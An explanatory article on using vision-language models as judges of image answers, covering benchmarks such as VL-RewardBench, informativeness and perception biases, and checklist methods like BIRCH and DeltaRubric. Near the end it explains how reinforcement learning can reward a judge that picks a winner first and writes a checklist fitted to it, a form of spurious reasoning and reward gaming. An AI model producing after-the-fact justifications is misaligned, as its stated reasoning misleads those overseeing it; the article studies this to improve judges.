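# Checklist-guided AI judging of answers about images

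## What a judge of image answers is asked to do

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When developers need to know which of two such answers is better, for many thousands of pairs, they often use another vision-language model as the judge. A judge can name the winner in one step. In checklist-guided judging, it first turns the points on which the answers differ into separate questions, checks each question against the image, and then names a winner. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how people use the verdicts and how researchers score them.

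### One image and two answers

Suppose a judge must compare two descriptions of a photograph that shows two brown horses beside a red fence. One reads "two brown horses beside a red fence", the other "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use this pair of captions in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* to show how they make training data by changing one colour word and keeping the length and style the same. Both sentences are fluent and plausible, so the judge has to look at the photograph to tell which is correct.

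The claim about the blue fence is a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. Mentioning a dog or a third horse that isn't in the image is also a hallucination.

A pairwise preference is the record of such a choice. Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, write it as

$$(I,\; x,\; y^A,\; y^B,\; z), \qquad z \in \{A, B\}$$

where *I* is the image, *x* the instruction, the two *y*'s the candidate answers, and *z* the answer that people preferred. The judge sees everything except *z* and has to produce a letter. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which its letter matches *z*. As Zou and colleagues point out, the label identifies the winner without the evidence for it. They also note that a detailed answer can deserve to lose to a concise one if the added detail includes visual claims that the image does not support.

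A direct verdict is a choice between the two answers without a checklist, whether or not the judge writes some free-form reasoning first. A rubric is any written set of criteria for judging. For instance, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, had the OpenAI model GPT-5.2 score answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethical consideration, and then took a weighted average. Those criteria are a rubric, but a score of 6 for accuracy isn't something a judge can look up in a photograph. A checklist is a rubric made up of questions, such as "What colour is the fence?", that can each be answered with a yes, a no or a short fact.

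Researchers already use itemised rubrics to grade single answers. *Genesis* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic, in which a judge scores the output against each item separately and the reward is the weighted sum

$$R = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m r_m$$

with *r* the score on item *m* and β its weight. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) a model writes a fresh checklist for each image and question. Where a trustworthy reference answer exists, the model must also confirm that this answer passes every essential item, because a faulty item would otherwise penalise correct responses.

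### What the verdicts are for

The simplest use of a judge is to rank models. Two models answer the same questions, the judge picks the better answer to each, and the developer counts each model's wins.

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and the judge picks which to keep. In *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, chose among eight answers from the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B. This raised accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard image questions from many disciplines, from 35.7% to 52.5%. Some of that gain presumably comes from GPT-4o's own knowledge, since a judge that can solve the question can also recognise the right answer.

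A judge's verdicts have a wider effect when they are used to train a model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, each with a marked winner, and adjusts a model's weights so that the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. The model learns directly from the pairs, so no separate scoring model has to run during training. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges as sources of such pairs for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The model's score on MMHal, a hallucination test on which higher is better, rose from 3.2 to between 3.9 and 4.2, depending on the judge.

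Reinforcement learning uses verdicts on answers that the model writes during training. In Zou and colleagues' method, a generator tries to improve on the answer that people preferred. A critic then compares the two answers in shuffled order, without being told which is new, and its choice sets the generator's reward.

A model whose judgements train another model in these ways is a reward model. Chen and colleagues separate generative reward models, which write out a critique or a verdict, from discriminative ones, which return only a number for each answer. The usual training objective for the number-returning sort is the Bradley–Terry loss,

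$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)\right]$$

where *r* is the score, *x* the image and prompt together, *y* with subscript *c* the preferred answer, *y* with subscript *r* the rejected one, and σ the logistic function. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Numbers are cheap: on one graphics processor, Chen and colleagues ran discriminative models through the whole of VL-RewardBench in 0.22 to 0.27 hours, against 0.40 to 0.52 for generative ones. A judge that writes a checklist generates text, so it starts on the expensive side.

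Suppose the judge prefers an answer that calls a red fence blue. DPO will make the model more likely to repeat that mistake, and reinforcement learning will reward it. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out over a large training set, but consistent ones will not. If a judge tends to favour answers that mention more objects, the trained model learns to mention more objects, including ones that are not in the picture.

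Li, Fan and colleagues built a scorer with this flaw. They trained it to rank human-written captions above model-written ones for the same images, and it learned to tell the two groups apart by something other than whether the captions were true. In every best-of-N test, it picked the more hallucinated caption.

The damage measured through DPO is less clear. In another experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues, one round of DPO on a model's own captions cut its hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0% when a trained scorer picked the pairs. When the pairs were picked at random, the rate fell to 41.2%, so more than half of the improvement came without a judge. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that the scorer's effect on the trained model has not yet been shown.

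### VL-RewardBench

To score a judge, researchers need pairs of answers for which people have already decided which is better. Li, Wei and colleagues assembled 1,250 such pairs, of which 183 cover general queries, 749 hallucination and 318 complex reasoning. The public release is slightly smaller, and later papers count 1,247 pairs. Half of the answers are at least 99 words long, so a typical pair has many more points of possible disagreement than the fence example.

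The pairs in the general and hallucination parts come from existing preference datasets and were chosen because small models misjudge them. Four vision-language models of about 7 billion parameters judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order. A pair was kept only if most of each model's three verdicts were wrong, which left 3,785 pairs. Human annotators then removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both answers were wrong, pairs of correct answers that differed only in style, and pairs with poor images or questions beyond graduate-level knowledge, leaving 932.

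The reasoning part needed new answer pairs because its sources, MMMU-Pro and the visual mathematics set MathVerse, supply only correct answers. Commercial models wrote the candidate answers, and Li, Wei and colleagues paired only those whose word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them and kept 318 of the 1,204 pairs.

This filtering explains some surprisingly low scores on VL-RewardBench. Qwen2-VL-7B got 28.3%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, but it was one of the four models whose failures were used to select the pairs, so a low score was almost guaranteed. On randomly sampled pairs from the same sources, Gemini models scored above 95%. VL-RewardBench measures accuracy on hard cases, so it is a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary ones.

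The annotators also tagged the kind of mistake in 895 pairs:

| Error | Pairs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 531 | whether an object is present |
| Recognition | 184 | text, position, scene or face |
| Visual attribute | 69 | a property such as colour |
| Counting | 60 | the number of objects |
| Other | 51 | |

Nearly 60% of the tagged pairs depend on whether something is in the picture, which is about as easy to check as any fact. Judges still get many of these pairs wrong when they give direct verdicts.

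### Overall and macro-average accuracy

Li, Wei and colleagues have each judge decide every pair five times with the answers in random order, and take the majority. They then report two figures. Overall accuracy is the share of all pairs that the judge gets right. Macro-average accuracy is the plain mean of the accuracies on the three parts. With *g*, *h* and *r* for general, hallucination and reasoning,

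$$\text{overall} = \frac{183g + 749h + 318r}{1250}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{g + h + r}{3}$$

Zhang and colleagues give these results, in per cent:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.5 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 51.4 | 82.9 | 61.8 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
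| DT2IT-MRM | 63.0 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 77.0 |

For GPT-5.2 the macro-average is (52.5 + 71.8 + 76.7) / 3 = 67.0. UnifiedReward-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it decides, scores higher than GPT-5.2 on overall accuracy but lower on the macro-average. The order reverses because the hallucination part holds 60% of the pairs. Ten more points on that part raise overall accuracy by 6.0 points but the macro-average by only 3.3, so the gain from any method that mainly helps with visible facts will look nearly twice as large in overall accuracy as in the macro-average.

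Papers sometimes report different scores for the same judge, so comparisons within one paper, under one protocol, are much more reliable than comparisons across papers. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o scored each answer separately and the higher score won. GPT-4o got 79.9%, about 14 points above its published score, but the researchers declined to present that as a benchmark result. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of another judge, R1-Reward, had always placed the better answer first. When they retested it, it scored 50.8%, but *Rationale Matters* (2026) still lists its score as about 72%.

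### Two companion benchmarks

Multimodal RewardBench is larger and broader, with 4,711 public pairs on general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 examples, covering multiple-choice questions, long and short answers, safety and video, so each example accounts for 0.6 points of the score. It uses both ordinary accuracy and a stricter measure, Acc+, which credits a judge only when it ranks every pair of answers to a prompt correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scores 68.2% on accuracy and 41.3% on Acc+.

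### Where judges stand

In 2024, the best overall scores on VL-RewardBench were 67.2% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.8% for GPT-4o, while the open Qwen2-VL-72B scored 39.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 70.2% in 2026, a modest advance for a general-purpose model, and it still does barely better than chance on the general queries.

Models trained specifically as judges have scored higher. *Rationale Matters* reports 75.2% for a judge that learns to write its own rubrics. DT2IT-MRM, a discriminative model, has the highest score in the table at 83.5%, but Zhang and colleagues both built and tested it. Its training data also draws on four of the datasets that supplied the benchmark's pairs. They removed overlapping examples, but the remaining training examples must still resemble those in the benchmark.

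*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* reports that frontier judges fall 10 to 25 points short of human agreement on MMRB2, a newer benchmark. Part of MMRB2 covers a different task, comparing images that models have generated or edited. On that part, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that direct verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices 75.1% of the time for generated images and 77.4% for edited ones.

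Researchers disagree about how well a benchmark score predicts usefulness. Li, Wei and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and the gain from best-of-N selection, but they used six judges and one downstream test, MMMU-Pro, which also supplied some of the benchmark's questions. Li, Fan and colleagues tested small scorers attached to a frozen model, on captioning as well as question answering, and found that accuracy did not predict the gain. They retrained one scorer on a model's own verified successes and failures, and the captions it selected had a hallucination rate 5.1 points lower than the model's default output. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy was 61.5%, lower than the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier scorers that had brought no such improvement.

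## Why direct verdicts go wrong

A judge that gives a direct verdict can go wrong in three ways, even on a point as simple as whether an object is in the picture. It may decide from the text of the answers and hardly use the image. It may use the image but misperceive it, counting two horses where there are three. Or it may perceive the image correctly and still prefer the false answer because that answer is more detailed or better argued. How much a checklist can help depends on how many of the errors come from each cause.

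### Taking the image away

A simple test of whether a judge relies on the image is to remove it and see how far the judge's accuracy falls. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on VL-RewardBench and on an older benchmark, MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 7,756 pairs of answers with human preferences. On the older benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. Across six judges and both benchmarks, the largest drop was 4.0 points, and two judges did very slightly better on the older benchmark without the image.

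This doesn't prove that judges ignore images, because a judge can do well without the image if the text reveals the right verdict, as it often does on MLLM-as-a-Judge. People preferred the more informative of the two answers in 68% of the pairs, so a program that always picked that answer would score 68% without opening an image. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested reached 68% with a direct verdict.

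Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the image or text that accompanies it. Their benchmark has 1,804 samples drawn from 29 earlier benchmarks. A judge scores an answer from 1 to 10, then scores it again after one of nine changes. Five should lower the score: a black image, a missing question, both at once, an unrelated image, or an unrelated question. The other four, such as a harmless visual transformation or a redundant caption, should not change the score.

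For the five damaging changes, Lee and colleagues measure how much of the possible fall in the score actually happens:

$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-\hat{y})_+}{y-1}\;\middle|\;y>1\right]$$

Here *y* is the original score, *ŷ* the score after the change, and the plus sign means that a rise counts as zero. An answer that drops from 9 to 5 gets (9 − 5) / (9 − 1) = 0.5. A judge that always drops to the minimum gets 1, and a judge that never lowers its score gets 0. Some of the results:

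| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
| Mean over all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

Judges almost always detect when an answer doesn't fit the question. They are much worse at detecting when it doesn't fit the image, which suggests that many of them give the image little weight. This neglect is common but not inherent to AI judges, which vary widely. Gemini 3 Pro catches mismatches with the image nearly every time, while GPT-5.1 and o3, both strong reasoning models, usually miss them. LLaVA-Critic-72B does worse than either, even though its developers trained it specifically to judge.

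A black image arguably leaves nothing to score, so requiring a score might exaggerate the fault. Lee and colleagues therefore gave three judges the option to abstain. They abstained on between 6.5% and 26.1% of samples, and their overall reliability on the rest was slightly lower than before.

### The pull of the more informative answer

A judge that makes little use of the image has to choose on some other basis. Zou and colleagues argue that this is usually informativeness, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. In one of their pairs of answers, the question is about the name of a park. One answer is that the image doesn't show the name. The other gives an invented name, with the false claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge preferred the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly,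 answered that the name could not be determined.

To measure this informativeness bias, Zou and colleagues needed a rating of informativeness that the answers' accuracy could not influence. They took the criteria common in judging prompts (accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail) and removed accuracy. They then showed GPT-4o the question and both answers, without the image, and asked which answer was more informative by the remaining criteria. Human raters did the same task on 100 pairs from each benchmark and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them.

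They then split each benchmark in two, according to whether people had preferred the more informative answer or rejected it. The bias is the gap in the judge's accuracy:

$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{rejected}}$$

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o got 85.3% of pairs right when people preferred the more informative answer but only 26.3% when they rejected it, a bias of 59.0 points. It chose the more informative answer in almost three-quarters of the pairs where people had rejected it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.9% and 39.3%. Overall accuracy still looks respectable because pairs where people rejected the more informative answer make up only 32% of the benchmark. If the two groups were the same size, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

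Informative answers tend to be long, and language models were already known to favour long answers. To separate the two effects, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and empty wording, then kept only the pairs whose lengths differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7. Length therefore explains part of the preference, but most of it remains when the answers are nearly equal in length.

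They go further and claim that judges choose the more informative answer even when they know it is wrong. They support this with worked examples like the park bench, but don't count how often it happens. The bias figure doesn't establish the claim either. A judge that examined the image but couldn't make out the relevant detail might sensibly choose the more informative answer, since people prefer it 68% of the time, and it would then show a large bias without ignoring anything.

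### BIRCH: correcting the answers first

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and then compare the candidates with its own answer. When Zou and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the pairs where people had rejected the more informative answer, but fell by 4.6 points on the others, which are more numerous, so overall accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 65.1%. The judge had started to penalize true details that its own answer left out. In one case it rejected an answer for giving the position of a "No Stop" sign, a correct detail missing from the judge's own answer.

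Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. If an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 and the image doesn't support that, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor, which keeps every true detail from both.
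3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and names a winner.

BIRCH runs the first two steps in one pass, so it takes two passes in total, compared with one for a direct verdict. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on a single graphics processor, the time per pair rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

Zou and colleagues tested eight judges and reported the change in bias for five of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent and bias in percentage points, with the direct verdict first and BIRCH second.

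| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench | Bias, MLLM-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 61.1 → 67.0 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 56.3 → 61.1 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6 → 73.4 | 57.6 → 61.5 | |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 59.5 → 64.5 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 56.0 → 60.0 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 54.7 → 57.5 | 29.5 → 27.5 |
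| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0 → 61.5 | 48.8 → 52.0 | |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2 → 59.5 | 44.8 → 47.3 | |

Every judge improved on both benchmarks. Llama 3.2 Vision had the largest gain in accuracy, 9.8 points, and the largest reduction in bias, 17.0 points. Gains were smaller on VL-RewardBench, where the largest was GPT-4o's 5.8 points. Weak models gained least, presumably because a judge must detect an error before it can correct it. When GPT-5 graded the texts for correctness, the original answers averaged about 3.2, anchors by LLaVA-1.5-13B 3.7, and anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.4.

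These results have two caveats. Zou and colleagues found labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. The errors they show look real (one label in VL-RewardBench favours an answer that reports a single track in the snow, where the photograph has several), but the corrections mean their scores aren't directly comparable with anyone else's. Also, on the pairs where people rejected the more informative answer, the five judges with reported figures got only 44% to 52% right with BIRCH, which is far better than GPT-4o's 26.3% but about the same as guessing.

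In the remaining failures, either the anchor is wrong or the judge chooses the wrong answer despite a sound anchor. In one example, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but the judge copied 5.2 million from one of the answers into the anchor. In another, the judge had a sound anchor for a question about what fills a balloon, but still chose the answer that was more informative in general and never named the gas.

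### One wrong detail in a fluent answer

Informativeness can't fully explain wrong verdicts, because judges also miss errors when both answers are equally informative. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) started from good answers and inserted one error in each. Their benchmark, FOCUS, has over 4,000 altered outputs of 40 types, and human annotators reviewed every one. Somewhat more than half of the benchmark concerns generated images. The part on answers about images has 1,253 answers with a real error and 473 with a harmless change, such as a paraphrase.

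Many of the errors are tiny. Strawberries become raspberries, or the rainbow sprinkles on a cupcake become chocolate ones. Khan and colleagues gave these answers to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, in three ways. The judge scored one answer alone, scored it against a correct reference, or chose between the original and the altered version. The table gives the range over the four judges, in per cent:

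| Method | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|
| Scoring one answer, plain prompt | 32.3–44.1 |
| Scoring one answer on named criteria | 24.6–33.3 |
| Scoring against a correct reference | 15.1–21.8 |
| Choosing between two, plain prompt | 13.1–22.8 |
| Choosing between two on named criteria | 11.6–15.7 |

Judges that scored single answers had the most trouble detecting two groups of errors. The first group is errors anyone can check against the picture: the wrong object, colour or position, an invented object, or an important detail omitted or replaced with a vaguer term. The second is errors of interpretation, such as calling a kimono a sari or including a contradiction in the description. Judges missed substantially fewer errors in both groups when they chose between two answers.

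Pairwise comparison did better, but the percentages somewhat overstate its advantage, because a judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, while a judge that scores one answer has no such baseline. Judges forced to choose also found winners where none existed, treating the two versions as equal in only 12% to 23% of cases when the change was harmless. The results for judges given named criteria need similar caution. Khan and colleagues count an error as missed only if the score stays the same on every relevant criterion, so more criteria give a judge more chances to register a change. Judges scoring on several criteria also changed their scores more often for harmless edits.

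These miss rates are much lower than GPT-4o's 74% on the pairs where people rejected the more informative answer. The judges are newer, which must account for some of the difference. These pairs are also easier in one respect, because the two answers are nearly identical and the judge can see what to check from the one place where they differ. Ordinary answers differ in many places, and a checklist is meant to pick out the differences that matter.

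The evidence is mixed on whether letting the judge reason for longer gives the same benefit. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning modes generally made judges more reliable, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 0.815 to 0.858 on their overall measure. But Khan and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets generally made pairwise verdicts on named criteria worse.

### Perceiving correctly and choosing wrongly

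In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) counted how often judges make errors like the one in the park-bench example. They took correct answers, changed only a visual detail such as a colour, a number or a position, and had judges choose between the two versions. They also asked each judge directly about the detail. When a judge chose the false answer, they attributed the mistake to poor perception if it had also got the direct question wrong. If it had answered that question correctly, poor perception couldn't explain the mistake.

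| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong, and failed the direct question | Wrong, but passed the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after Park's training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

For both untrained judges, more than half of the wrong verdicts came with a correct answer to the direct question. The same judges scored above 80% when the false answer also contained broken reasoning. So they were better at rejecting a bad answer when the text revealed the error than when only the image did.

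Park and colleagues turned this into a training method. Each training example has an image, a question and three answers: a correct one, one with a false visual detail but sound reasoning, and one with both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. The judge must rank them in that order. It receives a reward of 1 for the right order, 2/3 if swapping one pair of neighbours would correct the ranking, 1/3 if it would take two such swaps, and 0 for the reverse order. The reward is also 0 if the judge's output is in the wrong format. Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same input and its weights are adjusted to favour those with rewards above the group's average.

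With about 3,000 such examples, Flex-Judge's accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 9 points. Agreement with human preferences on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose less. With ties excluded, it increased from 62.3% to 64.5% for Flex-Judge and from 66.3% to 69.1% for a second judge, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The second judge improved more at ranking several answers, where its distance from the human order fell from 0.498 to 0.444.

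It isn't clear how much of that wider gain comes from the altered details. In a comparison with 10,000 examples per run, Flex-Judge reached 64.1% after training on ordinary preference pairs, 64.4% with pairs from the new data, and 64.8% with the three-way ranking. Ordinary pairs supplied most of the improvement. The large gain is on a test built the same way as the training data. It shows that judges can learn to catch this sort of error, but not how often such errors decide real comparisons.

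A plausible explanation can also sway a judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the image, question and answer fixed and varied only the explanation attached to the answer. On average across 14 judges, a plausible explanation made them more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. This also happened on questions the judges could answer by themselves. Telling a judge to answer the question before judging helped some models more than others.

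Cai and colleagues had judges assess one answer at a time. In a comparison of two answers, the effect might partly cancel out if both come with equally good explanations, but it would favour the wrong answer whenever that answer is better argued.

### Which errors a checklist could repair

A judge that passes a direct question about a detail can detect it, but may not have done so while comparing the answers. The last column of Park's table therefore mixes two causes, and the difference between them matters a great deal for a checklist. Some judges never checked the detail, while others checked it but based their verdict on something else.

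If the judge never checked the detail, a checklist should help, because it asks a question the judge can already answer. Park's figures give a rough ceiling. If a checklist always asked about the altered detail, the judge always acted on its own reply, and no correct verdict changed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would rise from 69.5% to about 86%, and Flex-Judge from 76.6% to about 91%. Real checklists will fall short because somebody has to find the right detail among many.

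There is some direct evidence that making a judge inspect its inputs helps. Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that makes the judge break the task into criteria, inspect the question, image and answer in turn, and then combine the findings. On their overall measure, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini from 0.612 to 0.645. LLaVA-Critic-7B rose only from 0.647 to 0.653, and a simpler instruction to verify all three inputs made that model worse. These gains are modest, and the prompt only loosely resembles a checklist, since it has no items written for the particular answers.

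A checklist does not correct a judge's misperception of an image. If the model sees two horses where there are three, it will give the same wrong count when it checks an item about the number of horses, and its verdict will rest on an explicit but false check. A checklist therefore would not help with the 14.0% and 9.4% of pairs on which Park's untrained judges failed the direct question. Better perception has to come from elsewhere, such as training or a stronger model to check the items.

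A judge can perceive correctly and still weigh what it perceives wrongly. The balloon example shows that a judge given an accurate reference can still pick the more informative answer. Khan and colleagues also found judges that mentioned an error in their written justification but didn't lower the score, though such cases were too few to change the overall findings. A checklist can prevent this if the item results determine the verdict. If the judge reads the results and then decides freely, it can still favor the more informative answer.

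Binding the verdict to the checklist items also has a drawback, because a judge that only looks for errors can't choose between two answers that both pass every factual check. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, often with good reason, since a true answer that explains more is more useful.

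## Planning the checks, then carrying them out

If judges often miss details they could have got right, one remedy is to make them list the details before they choose. *DeltaRubric* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with one vision-language model in two roles. The model first acts as the planner, reading both answers and writing a checklist of the points on which they disagree. It then acts as the verifier, running those checks against the image and naming a winner. Liu and colleagues train the model for both roles by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because the training data record which answer people preferred, but not whether a checklist was any good.

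### One model in two roles

Liu and colleagues blame many wrong direct verdicts on "lazy judging", in which the judge relies on its expectations about language instead of inspecting the image closely. Rubrics reduce this problem in text-only tasks. They are harder to use with images because the difference between two answers often depends on a small detail of the particular image, which a list written in advance is unlikely to cover. The model therefore writes a new checklist for each pair of answers.

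| Role | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | image, question, both answers | a neutral checklist of the points on which the answers differ |
| Verifier | image, question, checklist, and the answers to be compared | the results of the checks and a verdict |

For the photograph of two brown horses beside a red fence, answer A might be "Two brown horses stand beside a red fence while a dog sleeps in the grass" and answer B might be "Two brown horses stand beside a blue fence". Both answers mention two brown horses, so the planner can leave the horses out. It might write two items, "What colour is the fence?" and "Is there a dog in the picture?" The verifier checks the photograph and finds that the fence is red and that there is no dog. Answer A therefore includes a dog that isn't there, and answer B gets the colour of the fence wrong. The model still has to decide which mistake is worse.

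Restricting the checklist to disagreements keeps it short, which matters when answers run to a hundred words. It also means the judge will overlook any error both answers share, like the same wrong count of horses. But a shared error couldn't make one answer better than the other.

The checklist has to be neutral because the planner may already favour one answer. An item such as "Does answer B wrongly call the fence blue?" would pass the planner's opinion to the verifier, which might accept it without checking the image. BIRCH, which corrects both answers before comparing them, is more exposed to this problem than DeltaRubric because BIRCH's first pass hands over conclusions instead of questions.

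Using one model for both roles saves the developer from training and running two. But the two roles then share the same weaknesses, so if the planner misreads a detail in the image, the verifier probably will too.

### Learning from preferences

A developer could prompt an existing model to plan the checks and then carry them out. To make it better at both, the developer could fine-tune it on examples of good checklists, but someone would have to write them. Reinforcement learning requires only a label showing which answer in each pair is preferred, and existing datasets include these labels.

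Training works because a language model's output varies. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. The same pair of answers can therefore lead to different checklists and different verdicts, and training makes the more successful outputs more likely.

A common way to do this is GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and Park and colleagues used to train their judges. For a judge that writes its checklist and verdict in one output, a training step goes as follows:

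1. The model writes *G* outputs for the same pair.
2. A program compares each verdict with the human preference and assigns a reward, for instance +1 if they match and −1 if they don't.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage,

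$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* with subscript *i* is the reward of output *i* and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that five of seven verdicts are right. The mean reward is 3/7, or 0.43, and the standard deviation is 0.90. Each right output gets an advantage of (1 − 0.43) / 0.90 = 0.63, and each wrong one gets −1.58. If only two of the seven are right, the numbers reverse, and each right output gets +1.58. A success on a hard pair therefore counts for more than a success on an easy one.

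If the seven verdicts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Developers therefore look for training pairs that the model judges correctly only some of the time.

The weights then move in the direction that increases

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

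Here *o* with subscript *i* is output *i*, the bars give its length in tokens, and ρ is the probability of token *t* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the output. The objective favours raising ρ when the advantage is positive and lowering it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the incentive to move ρ more than a small distance ε from 1, so one lucky group can't change the model drastically. The last term, weighted by β, penalises drift away from a frozen reference copy.

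### A right verdict from a bad checklist

This objective assigns a single advantage to each output, so every token in the output gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the checklist, a check or the verdict. If the verdict is right, training makes the whole output more likely, including the checklist, even if it covered the wrong things.

A useless checklist can easily earn the reward, since a judge with two options will be right half the time by guessing. A useful checklist can also go unrewarded if the verifier misreads the image. Suppose the verdict is right 80% of the time after a useful checklist and 60% of the time after a useless one, and the model writes one of each. Only the useful checklist earns the reward in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4), only the useless one does in 12% (0.2 × 0.6), and they score the same in the other 56%. The reward favours the useful checklist on average, but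 this only becomes clear over many pairs.

More data solves that part of the credit problem, but it doesn't help if the verdict doesn't depend on the checklist. A model can pick a winner while it reads the answers, write a checklist that fits the choice, and then announce the winner. Its reward depends only on the choice, so the checklist may have no effect on the verdict. *Rationale Matters* describes this risk for rubrics in general, and *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that rewarding only final answers often leads to spurious reasoning.

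Developers can respond by giving credit to parts of an output. *V-Rubrics* tests this on a model that answers questions about images, not on a judge. It trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B on 50,248 examples, scoring separate parts of each response against a rubric and applying each part's credit to that part. The trained model did better than one trained using GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone, and the largest gains were on questions that depended on knowledge or visual detail. Both runs started from the same model, so the difference can't be due to a better starting point. A judge's checklist is a different kind of text, though, so the same scheme might not suit it.

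Dividing the judge's work into two roles also makes separate credit possible. A developer could run the verifier several times on one checklist *c* and compare its accuracy with that of the same model without a checklist:

$$u(c) = P(\text{right verdict} \mid c) - P(\text{right verdict} \mid \text{no checklist})$$

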